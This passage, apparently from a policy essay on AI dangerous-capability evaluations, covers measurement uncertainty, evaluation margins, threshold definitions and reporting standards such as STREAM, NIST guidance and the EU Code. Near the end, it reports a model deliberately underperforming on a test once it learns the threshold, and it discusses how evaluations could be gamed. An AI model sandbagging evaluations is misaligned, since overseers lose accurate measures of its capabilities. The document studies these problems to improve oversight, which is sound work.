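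The doubling time is uncertain. Early in 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours, but within about a month considered that much too conservative. On the old trend, a fourfold margin below a 20-hour threshold should have lasted roughly a year, but by May the interval for an early Claude Mythos Preview included 20 hours. Cotra expects AI to speed up its own development further as it improves, so the pace may change again. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, an eightfold margin would last just under 10 months instead of 11.

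Delays in testing and reporting also use up part of the margin. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation and skips some releases. In May 2026 it had no figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each may describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days earlier. In the worst case, a verdict is seven months old by the time it is replaced. At the faster doubling time, capabilities grow 3.9-fold in seven months, so a verdict would need a 3.9-fold margin in addition to the margin for its uncertainty.

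In addition to following the schedule, Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These promises shorten the gap only if the company notices the increase in capability or risk.

### How regular testing can miss a crossing

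In 2024, Bova and colleagues simulated how monitors can fall behind even when they keep testing. They put an AI system's danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and assumed that each test detects danger at one level. A test above the system's true level always fails. The estimate is the highest level at which any test detects danger, so it can be too low but never too high. If r(v) is the sensitivity of the tests at level v, the chance that monitors have detected nothing at or above a threshold y* when the true level is y is

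P(no detection) = exp(−∫ r(v) dv), with the integral running from y* to y.

The simulation compares two testing programmes, one four times as sensitive as the other. The threshold is 5, and danger rises by one unit per time step. The reported results match sensitivities of about 2 and 0.5 per unit.

| Programme | Chance of missing the crossing altogether | The same, if sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 |
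|---|---|---|
| More sensitive | close to 0% | about 10% |
| Less sensitive | just under 10% | about 40% |

When the less sensitive programme detects the crossing, it is 1.5 steps late on average in the first case, compared with 0.5 for the other programme. If the threshold lies above the level where testing drops off, both programmes miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

The bias matters even more for the margin. With a constant sensitivity of k, the estimate eventually lags the true level by about 1/k on average. For the less sensitive programme, this lag is 2 units, so a system exactly at the threshold would typically appear almost 2 units below it. The evaluators would still see a comfortable margin when none was left, unless their bias bound allowed for the lag.

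Bova and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and they explain that they could not get a sensitivity for the simulation from real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research. They also ruled out false positives, so every error is a missed crossing. But the drop in sensitivity is realistic, because evaluators write tests for the abilities they expect soon. METR ran short of long tasks in 2026 for roughly this reason.

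The paper also examines where to put a limited number of tests. If evaluators test only near the current level of danger, their bias grows as systems improve. If they test only around a distant threshold, they see no trend towards it and may cut their budget because of what the paper calls "false security". Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between the two levels. A follow-up test at the threshold is still the cheapest way to settle a close case for one model, but a developer that expects to test many models also needs tasks below the threshold.

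### Equal ratios are not equal steps

The lifetime formula treats every doubling as equally hard, but METR's tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AIs. Nguyen and Fithian found this by reanalysing the results of 26 AIs. METR assumes a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a flexible curve that never falls and has the same shape for every AI. In a second version, they also estimated a separate difficulty for each task.

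They then divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curves on four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this until they had predicted all five. On average, both versions were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Outside 2 to 30 minutes, the curve is close to straight. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the old and new methods give nearly the same results.

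At the faster doubling time, the formula gives 12 months for the horizon to grow from 3 minutes to a 30-minute threshold, although a small gain in ability could cover most of that distance. Current models are far beyond this range, but the curve may turn flat or unusually steep again beyond the longest current tasks. A 300-hour threshold could therefore be much closer to today's models than the ratio suggests, or much further away.

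A flat stretch in the curve makes it harder to forecast when the next model will reach the threshold than to judge whether the current one has passed it. If evaluators use the right curve, the stretch enlarges the margin and the uncertainty in hours together, so the chance that the current model is past the threshold stays the same. The forecast suffers more because it depends on how much ability the developer still has to add, and the same number of hours can represent different amounts of ability at different points on the curve.

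Evaluators could state the margin in units of ability instead. Nguyen and Fithian found that their ability estimates, once rescaled, almost reproduce METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), so METR's method may have been tracking ability. But ability has no everyday unit, and whether its steps are equal depends on the response curve the statistician assumes.

### Uncertainty about the threshold

The calculations so far assume that the threshold is an exact number, but many published thresholds are written in words. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Careful readers could disagree about how much help is significant and how much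 potential is serious.

Suppose a developer asks a panel of experts what success rate on its test would fit a description like this. Their answers average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Call this uncertainty in the threshold u_t and the uncertainty of the estimate u_x. If the two are independent, the uncertainty of the margin is given by

u² = u_x² + u_t².

Assuming normal errors and a flat prior, a model that solves 30% of the tasks has the following chances of being past the threshold.

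| Tasks | If u_t is 10 points | If u_t is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| 160 | 3.0% | 0.06% |
| 640 | 2.5% | 0.01% |
| No limit | 2.3% | 0.003% |

With a vague threshold, increasing the number of tasks from 40 to 640 reduces the chance of a missed crossing from 5.3% to 2.5%, and no number of tasks can reduce it below 2.3%. If the experts agreed on a definition that halved the spread of their answers, the chance would fall to 1.2% with the original 40 tasks. Once u_x is less than a third of u_t, adding tasks can reduce u by at most about 5%, so the developer should work on the definition instead.

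Metrologists call this component definitional uncertainty. It differs from ordinary measurement error because there may be no true value that the experts are failing to identify. In that case, the percentages are closer to the share of reasonable interpretations of the threshold under which the model has crossed it. The formula also changes if the two errors are correlated. If the threshold is the score of human novices on the same 40 tasks, a draw of unusually hard tasks lowers both the model's score and the threshold, so the errors partly cancel.

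A few words can narrow a definition with almost no effort and no testing. In its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic gives three details that each exclude some readings: a well-resourced team might have millions of dollars, the scarce experts might number in the hundreds, and the comparison might be with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

Developers can also make a threshold precise without removing the underlying vagueness. If a company sets the threshold at 50% on its own test, u_t falls to zero, but someone still has to judge whether 50% on that test amounts to significant help, so the vagueness moves into the bias bound. Anthropic says its looser wording leaves room for better assessment methods, but admits that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. The prospect of better methods is a fair reason not to fix one benchmark score for years,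 but a developer can still state before each test which results would count as crossing the threshold.

Thresholds can also move. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and it lists a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons among the changes of 26 May. After such a change, evaluators have to recalculate the margin even if the model is the same.

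### Results that serve other purposes

Someone choosing between two models needs to know the difference between their scores, and the threshold is irrelevant. Suppose one model solves 10% of the hacking tasks and another solves 15%. Fewer than 20 tasks are enough to show that either model scores below 50%, but reliably telling which is better would take about 940 tasks per model, or somewhat fewer if both attempt the same ones. Safety policies also include such comparisons. For example, Anthropic promises to analyse any "significantly more capable" release, which requires comparing it with earlier models, however far all of them are from a threshold.

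Measuring a trend also requires precision at every level. The standard uncertainty of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was about 0.56 doublings. If two models released six months apart each have independent errors of that size, the growth between them is uncertain by 0.8 doublings. Doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months also differ by 0.8 doublings over six months, so the two results could not distinguish them. Evaluators need results from many models, or errors that cancel because the models share them.

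A trend is also hard to measure from a short history. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on the WeirdML V2 benchmark. That benchmark had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect most changes of pace. Since how long a margin lasts depends on the doubling time, a developer whose model is far below a threshold may benefit more from a precise trend than from a precise score.

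Forecasters likewise compare a result with their own prediction. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 at Anthropic, so how strongly its result counts against Greenblatt's forecast depends on the lower end of its range. Anthropic's threshold of 2 doesn't matter for this comparison.

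To choose the strength of a safeguard, a developer needs to know how far past the threshold a model is. Suppose the developer wants at most 5% of hacking attempts to succeed, and two models are clearly above a 50% threshold. If a model succeeds 60% of the time without safeguards, the safeguards have to stop about 92% of the attempts that would otherwise work. For a model that succeeds 95% of the time, they have to stop about 95%. A developer with only a rough estimate can design safeguards for the upper end of the interval and accept that they may be stronger than necessary. Anthropic's risk reports must also explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, which depends on the size of the risk.

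When one test serves several thresholds, the threshold nearest the model's score determines the precision needed. With thresholds at 30%, 50% and 70%, a model that scores between 30% and 70% is at most 10 points from the nearest one. Even at 40% or 60%, where that distance is greatest, the standard uncertainty can be at most 6.1 points for a tolerated error of 5%.

The precision an auditor needs to check a developer's claim depends on the claim. If the claim is that the model is below a threshold, the auditor needs only enough precision to distinguish the model's score from the threshold. If the claim is a specific score, the relevant distance is between the developer's score and the auditor's. Suppose a developer reports 30% on 40 tasks and an auditor gets 45% on 40 others. The difference is only 1.4 times its standard uncertainty, too little to call the report wrong. With the same scores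 on 400 tasks each, it would be 4.4 times. If the threshold were 90%, the auditor could confirm with the small test that the model is below it, but could not tell whether the developer had reported the score honestly.

### Who has to show that a margin is wide

Developers whose models are far below a threshold can run smaller tests, put off expensive safeguards and attract less scrutiny. They also usually measure the distance themselves, so "far from the threshold" could become an excuse for testing too little. Competition adds to the temptation, because testing delays releases. Bova and colleagues describe how staff with a tight deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then spend their remaining effort justifying the dismissal.

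Anthropic's policy contains an example of the incentive. It guarantees an outside review only if Anthropic itself concludes that a model is past the automated-research threshold. If the company wrongly concluded that every model was below the threshold, no outside review of that conclusion would be guaranteed. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in any case, but doesn't have to.

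The best reply to the worry is to require the developer to show the margin, which takes few tasks if the margin is wide. If a model solves 10% of the hacking tasks, a test of about 13 tasks is enough to place it below 50%. Strong models need more testing than weak ones. If a developer says that its model is far below a threshold but can't demonstrate this with a few dozen well-run tasks, the model is probably closer to the threshold than the developer says.

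An evaluation that uses few tasks still needs good elicitation, and a developer that skips it has only asserted its margin from the threshold. To show that the margin exists, the developer has to publish the threshold it used, the estimate with its uncertainty, the largest bias it considers plausible and the date by which it expects the margin to run out. An outsider with access to the evidence should be able to check each of these.

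Bova and colleagues suggest a further check for when danger seems to be rising slowly and still well below a threshold. They propose that evaluators add tests at or near the threshold and write down in advance what results they would expect if their current estimate were right and if it were too low. A model far below the threshold should fail nearly all of these tests. If it passes several, evaluators learn, while there is still time to act, that the margin is narrower than they thought.

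None of this works when a threshold is only described in words. If a developer can't say what result would count as crossing the threshold, it can't show that its model is far from it, so it has no basis for choosing a less precise test.

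## What a single score hides and what to report instead

AI developers usually publish a capability test result as a score. To check a claim that a model is far from a threshold, an outsider also needs the threshold, the uncertainty of the score and the decision rule used to reach that conclusion.

### Three models that score 42%

Suppose three developers each announce that their new model scored 42% on a test of a dangerous capability. Model A attempted 200 hacking tasks, and its developer will strengthen the safeguards if the true success rate is 60% or more. Model B attempted 50 problems in troubleshooting virology experiments, with a threshold of 50%. Model C attempted 100 tasks that involved copying itself to other servers. Its developer set the threshold at 25%, because a model that copies itself even occasionally could be hard to contain.

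| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Threshold | 60% | 50% | 25% |
| Independent tasks | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| Margin | 18 points below | 8 points below | 17 points above |
| u from random error | 3.5 points | 7.0 points | 4.9 points |
| z | 5.2 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Position | Clearly below | Borderline | Clearly above |

Model A needs no new safeguards, Model C needs them, and Model B needs more testing. Readers who see only the scores can't tell these three cases apart, even with another decimal place.

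Readers sometimes can't tell which test produced a score. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5's score of 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH, which the company Artificial Analysis reported for the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. The paper draws on about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. A confidence interval based on one organisation's runs would not account for differences in setup between organisations.

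The answer format matters too. OpenAI's o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to pick one correct answer to each question. When they had to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). A threshold of 40% on the harder version would separate the two models, even though they scored the same on the easier one.

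### What two system cards of 2026 report

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the level at which the company considers a result notable on its automated tests on known biological weapons.

| Test | Notable level | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
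| Evading DNA synthesis screening | All 5 criteria for 10 of 10 pathogens | All 5 criteria for 1 of 10 |

These levels are on the tests' own scales, so readers can calculate the margins. On the virology questions, the model scores 0.36 above the expert average. Even if that test had only 50 independent questions, u would be 0.07, about a fifth of the margin. On the first long-form task, the margin is 0.01, so any u above 0.006 would make the result borderline. Anthropic shows 95% intervals in its chart of the virology questions and the DNA test but gives only the scores in the text. The caption for the long-form tasks mentions the 0.80 line but no interval.

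The card also lets readers estimate one source of systematic error, an update to the software for the virology questions. With the update, Claude Opus 5's score went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic considers these differences unimportant, which is reasonable when the margin is 0.36, but a shift of 0.03 or 0.04 on the first long-form task could have moved the model across the threshold.

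The card gives no rule for combining the results. Mythos 5.1 reached the notable level on three of the four lines in the table, and Anthropic concluded that it "may cross" CB-1, the threshold for known weapons. Nobody outside the company can tell whether reaching that level on only two lines would have led to the same conclusion. The omission does little harm here, and a more precise figure than 0.81 would have changed nothing, because Anthropic already treated earlier models as past CB-1 and applied the same kinds of protection to this one. According to the card, the company may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold once the relevant safeguards are in place.

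More depends on CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but the card gives fewer numbers for it that can be compared with a threshold. Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemistry experts gave the model a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. These three ratings average 2, with a standard error of 1, a quarter of the scale. Anthropic notes that no expert has yet given a model the top rating. But if one in five qualified experts would give it, a panel of three would produce no top ratings about half the time. The card doesn't state how many top ratings would have changed the verdict.

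Another exercise for the card compared teams that designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams with specialists scored slightly higher than the three without, though the best team without specialists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that generalists with the model's help largely overcome the gap in expertise. With only five teams, the size of the remaining gap is very uncertain, and the card gives no interval for it.

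A bound on systematic error is also missing. *Review of the CB risk determination*, the outside assessment of this verdict, examines a test in which the model and 57 people designed RNA sequences. The people could spend two to three hours, at a market wage of roughly $150 to $250 an hour, while the model had one million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources and ask Anthropic to show how the score changes with a larger budget, so that readers can judge how far it might rise.

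In the system card summary for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, Anthropic gives its verdicts without scores or intervals. It concludes that the model has not crossed CB-2 because it differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shares several weaknesses that had ruled that model out. For automated research, Anthropic reports that internal measures do not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. This threshold is a factor of two, but the summary gives no estimate to compare with it, so readers can't tell whether development sped up by a factor of 1.2 or 1.97. Elsewhere in the summary, Anthropic describes a difference in election-integrity results as within the margin of error.

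Comparing each model with the previous one is risky if the report doesn't also give the threshold. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn of a ratchet effect, in which comparisons with ever stronger models obscure a dangerous absolute level of capability. If five successive models each gain only 4 points, the last is 20 points ahead of the model the developer first judged safe.

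Anthropic writes its cards this way because of its policy. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the risk evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview, that policy has put less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk since February 2026. An overall assessment can include evidence that test scores don't capture. But Anthropic still reaches a yes-or-no verdict on CB-2, and readers need to know what would have made it a yes.

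Other developers left similar gaps in 2025. Reed and colleagues graded reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM standard, choosing them because they were among the most detailed. None of the reports gave concrete conditions that would have proved its conclusions wrong. For the virology test, only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, but it left out the human experts' scores that the other two developers included. Google DeepMind's chart of six biology and chemistry results compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest.

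Developers have room to report the missing items. The system cards collected for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) averaged about 30,700 words.

### A format with eight items

For each result that informs a decision about a threshold, a developer could report:

1. The threshold, on the same scale as the result. If the policy states it only in words, the report should explain who turned it into a number and how much they disagreed.
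2. The estimate, with the number of independent tasks and the number of runs of each.
3. The 95% interval, with a note on whether it applies to this set of tasks or to the whole class they came from.
4. A bound on systematic error in each direction, with the evidence for it.
5. The probability that the model has crossed the threshold, with the prior used to calculate it.
6. The decision rule, and the date on which the evaluators fixed it.
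7. The verdict, which is below, borderline or above.
8. The size of the error that would reverse the verdict.

Suppose the developers of all three models read samples of transcripts and conclude that weak elicitation could have lowered each score by at most 5 points, and that leaked answers or lenient grading could have raised it by at most 3. Before testing, they had all decided to clear a model if its score was more than 5 points plus 1.64u below the threshold, and to judge it to have crossed if its score was more than 3 points plus 1.64u above the threshold. Any other result is borderline, and they will apply the stronger safeguards while they run a larger test.

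| Item | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 60% | 50% | 25% |
| Estimate | 42% (84 of 200) | 42% (21 of 50) | 42% (42 of 100) |
| 95% interval, whole class of tasks | 35% to 49% | 28% to 56% | 32% to 52% |
| Largest plausible bias | 5 points too low, 3 too high | 5 points too low, 3 too high | 5 points too low, 3 too high |
| Probability of having crossed | Under 0.1% | 13% (6% to 33%) | Over 99% |
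| Margin the rule requires | 10.7 points below | 16.5 points below | 11.1 points above |
| Verdict | Below | Borderline | Above |
| Error that would change it | 25 tasks wrongly failed | 5 fewer successes, or 12 more | 10 tasks wrongly passed |

The probabilities assume a flat prior and normal errors. For Model B, the probability is 13% if there is no systematic error, 6% if the score is 3 points too high, and 33% if it is 5 points too low. A developer that published only the 13% would overstate how well it knew the risk.

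Readers can compare the errors in the last row with the developers' bounds. Twenty-five wrongly failed tasks would lower Model A's score by 12.5 points, two and a half times what the evaluators think possible. For Model C, ten of the 42 successes would have to be false.

The filled-in format also shows where further work would help. With the same score, Model A's developer could have stopped at about 40 tasks and reached the same verdict. If Model B kept scoring 42%, its developer would need about 730 tasks to clear the model. If better elicitation cut the first bias bound from 5 points to 2 without changing the score, about 180 tasks would be enough.

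METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a good model for most of these items.

### How laboratories and doctors report against a threshold

Testing laboratories already have to report some of this under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for their competence. When a laboratory states that an item meets a specification, it must identify the results concerned, the specification and the decision rule, unless the specification already contains the rule. The laboratory and the customer must agree on the rule beforehand. The test report must also include the measurement uncertainty if it affects whether the item meets the limit, so a laboratory can leave it out when the result is too far from the limit for it to matter.

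UKAS notes that many published test standards contain no decision rule, and some don't mention uncertainty. The laboratory and its customer then have to agree on the missing parts, such as a maximum uncertainty. AI developers are in a similar position when a policy describes a threshold only in words.

If a customer doesn't want a verdict, the laboratory can print the specification beside the result and let the customer decide, as long as nothing in the report implies that the item passed or failed. An AI developer could do the same when it publishes results for outsiders who have their own thresholds. It would still have to reach a verdict under its own policy, because there it is both the laboratory and the customer.

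Doctors who write treatment guidelines often use GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers lower the rating for problems such as bias or imprecision. To judge imprecision for a recommendation, they compare the confidence interval with the smallest benefit that would justify the treatment.

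Suppose a drug prevents 20 strokes per 1,000 patients, with a 95% interval from 12 to 28. If its side effects are mild, a panel might recommend it for any benefit above 10, and the interval is precise enough. If the side effects are serious and the panel wants a benefit of at least 15, the same interval crosses the threshold, and the reviewers lower the certainty rating. They may also lower it when the interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold but the trials were small, because large benefits in small trials often turn out to be exaggerated.

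GRADE rates bias separately from imprecision, so evidence from a huge trial with a faulty design can still lose a level of certainty. The same separation would be useful for AI tests, where a narrow interval can make a poorly elicited score look trustworthy. But a panel can't tell from a low rating whether the flaw could change its recommendation.

Threshold analysis addresses that question. Statisticians calculate how far each piece of evidence could shift before a different treatment became the best choice, and which treatment that would be. Suppose a panel recommends one painkiller because it reduces pain by 12 points, compared with 9 for the alternative. The recommendation changes if the first figure is more than 3 points too high. A badly run trial that might have exaggerated that figure by 5 points could therefore change the recommendation, but an exaggeration of 2 points would not.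 The last item in the eight-item format applies the same method to a single threshold. Medical reviewers can often estimate the bias by comparing well-run and badly run trials of the same treatment, but AI evaluators seldom have several independent tests of the same model.

### STREAM, NIST and the EU Code of Practice

STREAM comes closest to the eight items. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and set out 28 criteria for a single chemical or biological benchmark. For full marks, a developer must state which scores would indicate that a capability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before the test. It must also give an uncertainty measure and the number of runs, explain which results would have overturned its conclusion, and state whether it registered those results in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. If a model is just below a threshold, McCaslin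 and colleagues also ask how long the developer expects it to stay there.

STREAM doesn't require a developer to combine these figures, so a developer could report them all and meet the criteria without pointing out that the verdict depends on the setup. STREAM's sample texts, which describe an invented model, provide an example. In one sample, a score below 60% on a test is strong evidence that a capability is absent. In another, a model scores 47.3% in the standard setup, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. If both samples referred to the same test, the margin would be 12.7 points, nearly five times u, and the model would look safe. But with extra software, a larger budget and the best of five attempts, the model scores 63.7%. This elicitation gap of 16.4 points is larger than the margin, so the score would no longer be below 60%.

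NIST's guidance focuses more on calculating a score and its uncertainty than on comparing the score with a threshold. NIST invited comments on a draft guide of voluntary practices, AI 800-2, until the end of March 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the part on reporting covers statistical analysis, sharing details and data, and qualifying claims. The draft partly acknowledges systematic error by warning that a statistical analysis may leave out effects such as the wording of prompts.

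In a second publication, *New Report*, NIST wants evaluators to state whether "accuracy" means accuracy on a fixed set of questions or across a wider class of questions, and what statistical assumptions they make. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Laboratories have also found the word ambiguous. UKAS gives the example of a scale with "an accuracy of 0.1 kg", which could refer to the error, the uncertainty or the smallest step on the display.

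The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals more directly with decisions. Companies that sign it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities and add a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements and other uncertainties. For each model, they send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision to release it, describes the safety margin and sets out the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. The public may get only a summary of this report. Companies may express the margin in any form, and the Code sets no confidence level or acceptable chance of failing to detect that a model has crossed into a higher tier.

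| Item | ISO/IEC 17025 | STREAM | NIST guidance | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the test's scale | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Interval or other uncertainty | If it affects the verdict | Yes | Yes | No set form |
| Bound on systematic error | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Probability of having crossed | No | No | No | Optional |
| Decision rule | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
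| Error that would reverse the verdict | No | Partly | No | Partly |

Every column only partly covers the bound on systematic error. Laboratories include known sources of error in the uncertainty, STREAM requires details of the elicitation, and the Code requires a safety margin, but none of them calls for a separate figure that readers could compare with the distance to the threshold. A developer that already follows STREAM would need only two or three sentences to add this figure and the size of the error that would reverse the verdict.

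### Gaming, hazards and coarse verdicts

A developer knows the threshold whether or not it is published, so it has a target to stay under either way. It could train a model to do badly on one test, or choose a bias bound just small enough to keep the result below the threshold. Publishing the threshold makes some kinds of gaming visible. If a developer claims that the bias is at most 5 points and the verdict would change at 5.5, readers can see that the verdict depends on that claim. They can also see if the threshold moves from 50% to 55% shortly before a release.

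A more serious problem is that the model might learn the threshold and deliberately underperform, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the arithmetic test by Meinke and colleagues. Published thresholds are likely to end up in the training data of later models. Developers can give the exact threshold to a third party before a test and publish it afterwards, then use a new test with a different threshold for the next model. This reduces the risk, but a capable model could still guess roughly where the threshold lies. Developers therefore need to test for deliberate underperformance whether or not they publish the threshold.

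Some details of biological and chemical tests could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues give the examples of instructions for acquiring weapons or for the critical parts of an attack. They allow a developer to withhold such details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which then publicly confirms what it has seen. The eight items need few of these details. An attacker would learn almost nothing about how to make a weapon from a threshold of 60% on a private test, but would learn more from a list of the steps at which the model failed. Evaluators can share that list with the independent body alone.

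Many thresholds have no number attached, which is a strong objection to making the format compulsory for every policy, but developers can often follow it in part. In one of STREAM's samples, eight biosecurity experts agree over three rounds that a score of 45% to 65% is moderately concerning and anything above that is highly concerning. The sample score of 47.3% is borderline for the first level and clearly below the second. If a panel rates the model directly, as for CB-2, the developer could commit in advance to a count, such as two top ratings from ten experts. If even that is impossible, the developer should write that it has no threshold on any measurable scale, so that readers know the verdict is a judgement and the nearby scores did not determine it.

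A verdict can hide as much as a score. Two models can both be reported as "below" the same threshold when one has a 0.01% chance of having crossed it and the other has a 4% chance. A reader who considers a missed crossing 99 times as bad as a false alarm would clear only the first model. Printing the probability beside the verdict lets readers who weigh the two errors differently apply their own rule.

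Neither the verdict nor the probability shows whether a model fails the same tasks every time. Researchers at Princeton University tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that the same agent often succeeds at a task in one run and fails at it in the next. They object that accuracy alone doesn't distinguish an inconsistent model from one that always fails the same tasks. The difference can decide which side of a threshold a model is on. If Model A always solved the same 84 tasks, an attacker who let it try five times would still succeed at 42% of them. If it had an independent 42% chance at every task on every attempt, it would solve about 93% within five attempts, far above the 60% threshold. The developer has to decide whether its threshold refers to one attempt or several before it can report a margin. It should also publish the result of every run on every task, or give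 the results to an outside reviewer if they are sensitive, so that others can recalculate the verdict for attackers who make more attempts.
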